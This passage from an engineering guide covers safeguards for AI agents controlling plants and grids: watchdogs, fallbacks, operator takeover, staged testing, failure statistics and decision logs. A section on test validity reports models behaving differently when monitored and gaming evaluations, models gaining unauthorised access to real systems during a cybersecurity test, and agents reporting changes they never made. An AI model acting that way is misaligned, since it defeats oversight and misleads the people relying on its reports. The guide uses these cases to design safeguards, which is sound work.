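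Bumpless transfer, in which the fallback starts from the agent's last output, works well when the agent stops responding while the plant is steady. But if the agent's last command was wrong, bumpless transfer can prolong the mistake. For example, if the agent has nearly closed the cooling valve, the fallback starts with the valve nearly closed too. After a bad command, the fallback should start from the last value that passed the checks or go straight to full cooling, even though this makes the output jump.

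*What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer* describes another common method, which sets the controller's setpoint to the present measurement when automatic control begins. If an agent had let the hypothetical reactor drift from 400 K to 405 K, the fallback would try to hold it at 405 K, where a person has only two minutes to respond to a loss of cooling. The fallback should instead keep the approved setpoint and bring the reactor back to it at a safe rate.

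### Sizing a watchdog

A watchdog is a timer that the agent has to reset with a regular signal. If the signals stop, the watchdog cuts the agent off and starts the fallback. With one signal a second, three missed signals before the watchdog acts, and two seconds for the transfer, the total is

3 × 1 + 2 = 5 seconds

The worst case is an agent that stops responding just as a disturbance begins. A single voltage dip could cause both by disrupting the plant and the agent's computer. The five seconds, plus any time the fallback needs to choose its first action, must then fit within the available decision time.

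| Situation | Available decision time | Is five seconds fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Falling grid frequency, as in Great Britain in 2019 | Less than 5 seconds | No |
| Vessel that boils over two minutes after losing its cooling | 40 seconds | Yes |
| Hypothetical reactor at 405 K without cooling | About 2 minutes | Yes |
| Isolation room before the airflow reverses | None | No |

For the grid and the isolation room, a local controller should run the fast loop all the time, while the agent only adjusts the controller's settings. If the agent stops sending commands, the frequency response or the airflow then continues without a transfer of control.

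A shorter timer causes more false alarms. At one signal a second, a network that loses 1% of signals at random will drop three in a row about once every 12 days. Sending ten signals a second and waiting for five missed ones cuts the watchdog's reaction time to half a second and false alarms to about one every 32 years. But real networks often lose signals in bursts, and a half-second interruption would set off this faster watchdog every time. The engineers should measure how long such gaps last on the actual network before choosing the timer.

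The signal also has to come from the part of the software that makes decisions, because a separate routine could keep sending it after the decision-making has frozen. The signal can include the time of the latest measurements the agent used, so that the watchdog can reject a signal based on old data.

A watchdog detects when an agent stops sending commands, so it won't catch one that sends a dangerous valve position every second. A filter or a Simplex switch may catch the bad command. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) adds a trigger based on the agent's own uncertainty. When an uncertainty score passes a threshold, a conventional optimizer takes over the local grid. The designer sets the threshold so that the fallback covers a chosen percentage, such as 95%, of a set of known critical states. That percentage does not apply to hazards outside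 the set.

### When a cloud-hosted model disappears

An agent that runs in a distant data centre can fail for reasons unrelated to the plant, such as a cut cable, an expired password or an outage at the supplier. The watchdog and the fallback therefore have to run on site, on equipment that needs no outside connection.

Cloud outages can also last much longer than software crashes. Holding a setpoint may be acceptable for ten seconds but not for ten hours, so the designer has to work out how long the fallback can run the plant. If the limit is four hours, the fallback should begin a controlled stop early enough to finish within that time. A grid or an isolation room needs a fallback that can run indefinitely.

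Reconnecting the agent creates another hazard, because delayed commands may arrive together. Each command should carry an expiry time, after which the local controller should discard it. Once the agent is reconnected, the controller should only check and record its proposals until someone confirms that they suit the plant's present state.

### Handing over to a person

Human operators are often a disappointing fallback, although they can deal with situations that nobody programmed. Bainbridge (1983) gave two reasons in *Ironies of Automation*. Operators who only monitor a plant lose the fine timing that manual control requires, so they may make the plant oscillate when they take over. They also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

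Operators who take over from an agent also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one. In the hypothetical reactor at 400 K, there are about 16 minutes to make a decision after cooling fails, so an operator who had not been following the reactor could spend all of that time catching up.

An automatic controller can make a fault harder to handle by hiding it until the controller can no longer compensate. Suppose a cooling pump slowly weakens and the agent keeps opening the coolant valve wider to hold the temperature constant. The operator sees a normal temperature until the valve is fully open, and then takes over a plant that is warming and has no spare cooling. An alarm when the valve is more than 80% open would warn the operator earlier.

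Recent studies have measured some loss of skill, though not in plant operators. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop.

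The effect may begin quickly. In *Borrowed or kept*, an experiment on writing, researchers told some participants to adopt AI output. Twenty minutes later, working without the AI, these participants reasoned worse than people who had never used it. Participants who had to commit to their own position first did no worse than people who had never used it. When time allows, a plant could ask operators to record what they would do before they see the agent's proposal. Writing an argument is very different from running a reactor, so the plant would need to measure whether this helps.

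Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Real failures are too rare to provide enough practice. If an agent fails twice a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew takes over only once every two and a half years on average. Bainbridge also concluded that if failures can develop within seconds and their consequences would be unacceptable, a plant without a reliable automatic response should not be built.

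### Many sites falling back at once

A fallback that is safe at one site can endanger a grid when hundreds of sites use it at once. For example, many data centres already switch to their own backup power when the grid voltage is disturbed.

On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure disabled a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. The grid's protection cleared the fault correctly, but data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect. PJM, the regional grid operator, put the total at about 3,800 MW and brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

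No single site needs to be large for this to happen. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) describes a similar event of about 1,500 MW in July 2024, in which roughly 60 separate connections dropped between 2 and 85 MW each. NERC's *Incident Review* records that the frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, but the voltage reached 7% above nominal and operators had to switch off equipment that was raising it. Each site's settings were reasonable for protecting its own computers, but Power Magazine attributes the problem to companies copying the same design from campus to campus.

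AI agents that rely on the same cloud model could all fail at once. Suppose 500 grid batteries are each delivering 4 MW when the model goes offline, and each battery's fallback is to stop delivering power. The grid would immediately lose 2,000 MW. If no reserves responded, the frequency on Great Britain's grid as it was in August 2019 would take about five seconds to fall to the level at which relays disconnect customers.

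It would be safer for each battery to hold its output, keep responding to the local frequency, and wait a random time of up to ten minutes before reducing its power. If each battery then stops quickly, the fleet loses about 200 MW a minute, which gives the control room time to bring in other supplies. The grid operator should still count the fleet as a single possible loss when deciding how much reserve to hold, because a faulty update could make all the batteries stop immediately.

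Sites also need to return to the grid gradually. Some data centres count voltage disturbances and, after a certain number, stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand, according to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*. Manual reconnection prevents a sudden return, but the grid operator has to know which sites are still on backup power. For agents that reconnect sites automatically, the supplier should stagger the reconnections and let the grid operator delay them.

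## Testing the arrangement and reviewing what the agent did

Safeguards that each work alone can still fail in combination. For example, a watchdog may hand control to a fallback controller within two seconds, as designed, but the fallback controller may have stopped receiving measurements after a software update. The owner therefore has to test the agent, its safeguards and the staff together. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), an essay from a company that tests AI models, notes that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

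### The order of the tests

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, recommends starting on equipment built for testing and moving to more realistic systems that include real hardware. Only then should the owner test in the live plant. The guidance gives no pass marks. The owner should write them down before testing begins, since it is tempting afterwards to set them at whatever level the agent reached. Reasonable starting points would be:

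| Stage | What happens | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The agent receives recorded measurements and proposes actions | Every proposal is on time and within limits, and experienced operators accept the reason for each large difference from what staff did |
| Simulation | The agent controls a model of the plant | The plant stays within its safety limits in every scenario on the hazard list, even when engineers change the model's key figures by their likely error |
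| Hardware in the loop | Real controllers, interlocks and networks run a simulated plant | The slowest response meets the time budget, and every deliberate fault starts the intended safeguard |
| Shadow running | The agent receives live measurements, but its commands go only to a log | Across the full range of operating conditions, the agent misses no deadline and proposes nothing that would break a limit |
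| Limited authority | The agent controls the plant within narrow limits | Trips, rejected actions and overrides stay below the agreed thresholds, and every crew passes a takeover drill |

Replay takes few resources and can include real emergencies, such as the British grid's frequency on 9 August 2019. But the recording does not change in response to the agent's actions, so if the agent opens a valve in minute three, the recording still shows it closed in minute four. Replay can therefore expose a bad agent, but it cannot show that a good one would keep the plant stable. A simulation can show this to the extent that its model matches the plant.

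Shadow running adds the noise and gaps of real sensors, but the agent's proposals still don't affect the plant. Suppose operators hold a room at 20 °C and the agent would set it to 19 °C. It may propose the same change every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, although it would have made the change only once if it had control. Engineers should judge each proposal individually and not use the number of proposals to predict how often the agent would act.

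Shadow running cannot reveal oscillation, so the agent's first real authority should be narrow enough that its worst command does no harm. Before that stage, the team at Yokkaichi added a useful step: operators typed the agent's valve values into the control system themselves. They could see how the plant responded and still refuse any move, but this method suits only slow plants.

A retrained model should go through the stages again. Engineers can automate most of the replay and simulation, so repeating them takes much less work than running them the first time.

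### Timing the whole chain

A model's computing time is only part of the delay. In the hypothetical vessel that boils over 120 seconds after its cooling fails, the time budget allows 10 seconds for detection, 40 for the decision and 20 for the valve to open, so the valve must be fully open within 70 seconds of the failure. That leaves 30 seconds for the cooling to take effect and a 20-second margin.

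An engineer can test the response time by feeding a false temperature signal into the wiring at the sensor while one recorder logs both the signal and the valve's position. Using a single recorder avoids the problem investigators had in Spain, where clocks at different sites disagreed. The false signal bypasses the sensor, so the engineer has to measure the sensor's delay separately and add it to the result.

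Suppose the total averages 52 seconds over 20 runs, but one run takes 81. The arrangement fails because that run is 11 seconds late and would have used more than half of the 20-second margin. The owner then has to shorten the delay or give the task to an interlock.

Timing tests should include bad conditions, such as an alarm flood, a busy network and a cloud-hosted model at peak hour. A real disturbance may bring several at once. Engineers should also time the other ways of controlling the valve, including the reviewer's decision, the watchdog's transfer and the interlock.

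### Deliberate faults

With real hardware connected to a simulated plant, engineers can create faults that would be too dangerous to try on the live one.

| Deliberate fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A temperature sensor freezes at a normal reading | A comparison with a second sensor exposes the fault, and the agent loses permission to raise the temperature |
| A reactor's flow meter reads 10% low | The weight of the feed tank exposes the error before too much unreacted chemical builds up |
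| The network delivers five minutes of old commands at once | The local controller discards them |
| The agent signals on time but uses old data | The watchdog rejects the signals and starts the fallback |
| A cooling valve stays shut after a command to open | The fallback detects this from the measured position and uses another way to cool |

A test can fail even if the outcome is safe. For example, if the watchdog did nothing and the high-temperature trip had to save the simulated reactor, the test has shown that the watchdog is broken.

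Testing ten faults in each of five plant states takes 50 tests, and testing every pair of those faults in each state adds 225. Pairs are worth the effort because one event, such as a voltage dip, can cause both faults.

### Takeover drills

In a takeover drill, a supervisor cuts off the agent without warning and measures the time until the operators' first correct action reaches the equipment. The operators should have to notice the problem themselves, unlike the operators in Bridges's drills. Drills for fast or dangerous faults should be run on a training simulator. On a slow plant in a steady state, operators can practise on the real equipment with the interlocks active.

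CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. At least one drill should therefore show a plausible but wrong value on the main screen, so that operators can find the error only by checking another instrument.

Every crew has to pass, because an average can hide a crew that is too slow. After the hypothetical reactor loses its cooling at 400 K, people have about 16 minutes to decide. If four crews take six minutes each and the fifth takes 20, the average is 8.8 minutes, but every fifth shift lacks an adequate human fallback. Until the fifth crew improves, the agent should not run on its shifts unless an automatic fallback can do the whole job.

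### What a run without failures proves

If an agent fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 300 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If only 20 tests are run, the bound is 14%, so 20 timing runs that all met the deadline would still provide little evidence about rare slow responses.

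A few tests can miss even common behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity test in which an Anthropic model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing none of these actions.

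For an agent that runs continuously, the equivalent calculation uses its failure rate λ and the test time T:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives T ≈ 3/λ

To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 hours, the owner needs to test it for about 30,000 hours without a failure. Each failure lengthens the test.

| Failures during the test | Hours needed | Years of continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3.4 |
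| 1 | 47,000 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 7.2 |

The trouble-free year at Yokkaichi was less than a third as long as the shortest of these. Even an agent that fails on average once in 100,000 hours, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 hours.

Updates make the problem worse because evidence about one version of the model may not apply to the next. If a supplier replaces the model every four months, each version runs for about 2,900 hours. Running that long without a failure shows only that the version fails less often than about once in 1,000 hours.

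Faster ways to collect hours provide weaker evidence. Thirty plants running the same agent accumulate 30,000 hours in six weeks, but some kinds of rare weather may not have occurred at any of them in that time. A simulator running at 1,000 times normal speed takes 30 hours, but it includes only the hazards its builders knew about.

The tests also have to be independent. If 300 tests are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and each scenario always gives the same result, the owner has only 30 independent tests and an upper bound of 9.5%.

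These numbers are the main reason to rely on the simpler safeguards for proof. Suppose a plant can accept harm from no more than one in 10,000 of the agent's dangerous commands. Testing the whole arrangement as a single unit would take 30,000 such commands without harm. If the plant has a trip and a relief valve that fail independently, each needs to work in all but one in 100 cases, which takes 300 successful tests apiece, or 600 in total. (Multiplying the two 95% bounds gives a combined figure with at least 90% confidence.)

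Simple equipment is also easier to test. A shut-off valve has one function, and engineers can use failure records from similar valves. An agent's response depends on the state of the whole plant, and no test programme can cover every state.

The owner still needs to know how often the agent pushes the plant to its trip limits. Showing that it does so less than once a year takes three years without a demand on the trip. An owner who cannot wait that long can install a trip reliable enough to handle frequent demands.

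### Why good conduct in tests may not carry over

All of these calculations assume that the agent behaves in service as it did in the tests, which is doubtful for language models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. UK AISI also advises caution about its own tests for sabotage, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated.

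A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. They discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents Anthropic had found by then partly to weak operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

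An agent that recognises a simulator may be more careful there than in the live plant, and one that mistakes the live plant for a simulator may be careless with real equipment. Before giving an agent authority, engineers should remove any instructions and labels left over from the simulation. This removes one cause of confusion, but the agent may still wrongly infer that it is in a simulator.

Better results from a newer model are hard to interpret. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than the one in the cybersecurity incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models could have behaved better because their training improved or because they recognised that they were being tested. A plant owner, who knows less about the model than either organisation, is unlikely to be able to tell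 which explanation applies to a new agent.

Evidence that a model does not recognise tests may soon be out of date. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Suppliers can test for this awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines how well four models could distinguish evaluation from real use, and an owner could ask suppliers for similar results for each new version.

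This evidence comes from language models, mostly doing software tasks. A reinforcement-learning controller that reads a few dozen measurements is much less able to recognise a test, though it can still meet conditions in the plant that the simulator never produced.

The safest approach is to test the safeguards without relying on the agent's conduct. Engineers can replace the agent with a program that sends the worst commands the limits allow. If the plant stays safe, the result holds even if the agent acts differently in tests than in service. Engineers can also compare the agent's commands in service with those it proposed during shadow running, when it had no control of the plant, using similar plant states. A large unexplained difference is a reason to withdraw the agent's authority.

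### Logs that let people reconstruct a decision

When an agent acts faster than people can review its actions, people do much of their work afterwards. This work continues for as long as the agent is in service, because a new season, a worn valve or a software update can change how well the agent performs.

Many electricity companies are poorly prepared for this work. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. That is one person's judgement, but regulators also lack information. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered companies to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and their procedures for managing them. Utility Dive reported that the regulator considered the extent of AI use in the state's utilities unclear.

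Logs can easily miss an agent's decisions to do nothing. A separate Utility Dive article on cybersecurity gives the example of an AI tool that reduces 10,000 daily events to 500 alerts, and argues that most utilities could not explain why it dismissed the other 9,500. Reviewers would face the same problem with a plant agent that ignored a rising temperature, so the log should include the times when the agent could have acted but did not.

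For each decision, the log should record:

- the measurements the agent received, and when each was taken
- the versions of the model and its instructions, and the limits in force
- the agent's proposal, and whether a filter accepted, changed or rejected it
- the command that reached the equipment, and the position the equipment then took
- any action by an operator

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the agent or an operator closed a valve. A separate program should write the log, because agents can report changes they never made, as they did in Joo and Kim's dry-air plant.

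The reason for a decision is the hardest part to recover. A language model's explanation may leave out what influenced the decision. Investigators can learn more by giving the same model the same measurements and changing one at a time. They should repeat each run many times, because suppliers usually build some randomness into language models. The contract should also require the supplier to keep old versions available, because a cloud supplier may otherwise retire the model before the investigation starts.

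Storage is rarely a good reason to keep less data. Recording 200 measurements a second at eight bytes each takes about 50 gigabytes a year. Capturing fast grid events requires many more readings per second, but the recorder can limit these to the period around a disturbance.

Logs are useful only if people keep them long enough and know where they all are. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases like the break-ins, but missed a set that also involved internet access. In August 2026 it found that set, which contained an incident from January. If the company had deleted transcripts after 90 days, it might never have found the incident. Its next search covered about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million of them for review by an AI model, which found no further cases as serious.

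A plant's reviewers also have to be selective. An agent that acts every second makes 86,400 decisions a day. If ten are wrong and a person checks 50 at random each day, they will find a mistake about once every six months. It is better to start with decisions that a filter changed, that operators reversed or that brought the plant close to a limit. A small random sample is still worthwhile, because it may reveal a kind of mistake that the filters miss.

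### Warning counts and withdrawing authority

Counting trips, commands clipped by a limiter, actions rejected by a filter, and operator overrides gives early warning of problems. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI, but they leave the owner to choose the values.

Staff can start from normal variation when setting an alarm threshold. For example, if a filter rejected an average of four actions a week during the limited-authority trial and rejections occur at random, it will reject ten or more in 0.8% of weeks. A threshold of ten would therefore give a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If the true average doubles to eight, the count will reach ten in 28% of weeks, so staff will usually learn of the change within a month or so. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

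One serious event should be enough to remove authority without waiting for a trend.

| Event | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| One of its commands causes a trip or gets past a limit | It loses all authority immediately, and the fallback takes over |
| It fails to act when it should, or the plant leaves the tested range | The same |
| A filter rejects ten or more actions in a week | It returns to shadow running |
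| The share of clipped commands doubles | Engineers narrow its limits and look for the cause |
| Two operators override the same kind of action | It loses authority over that action until someone has reviewed both cases |

The control system should apply the first two rules automatically, because a manager who sees the agent's savings every day may be slow to give them up. An owner may also be tempted to read clipped commands as a sign that the limits are too tight, when they may equally mean that the agent is pushing towards a state nobody has tested.

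A fall in the counts also needs an explanation. If rejections drop from four a week to none, the agent may have improved, or the filter may have stopped working. Engineers can test the filter by disconnecting it from the equipment and sending it a command it should reject.

UK AISI's response to its own incident shows one way to restore permission. It paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and committed to tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of its test design before resuming them. About two months after reporting the incident, it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

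A plant owner should likewise set conditions for the agent's return. A quiet period is a weak condition, because an agent that causes a serious event every two months on average still has a 61% chance of getting through any given month without one. Engineers should first reproduce the failure in simulation, then show that the correction prevents it. If they cannot reproduce it, they do not yet know what to correct, and the agent should stay in shadow running.
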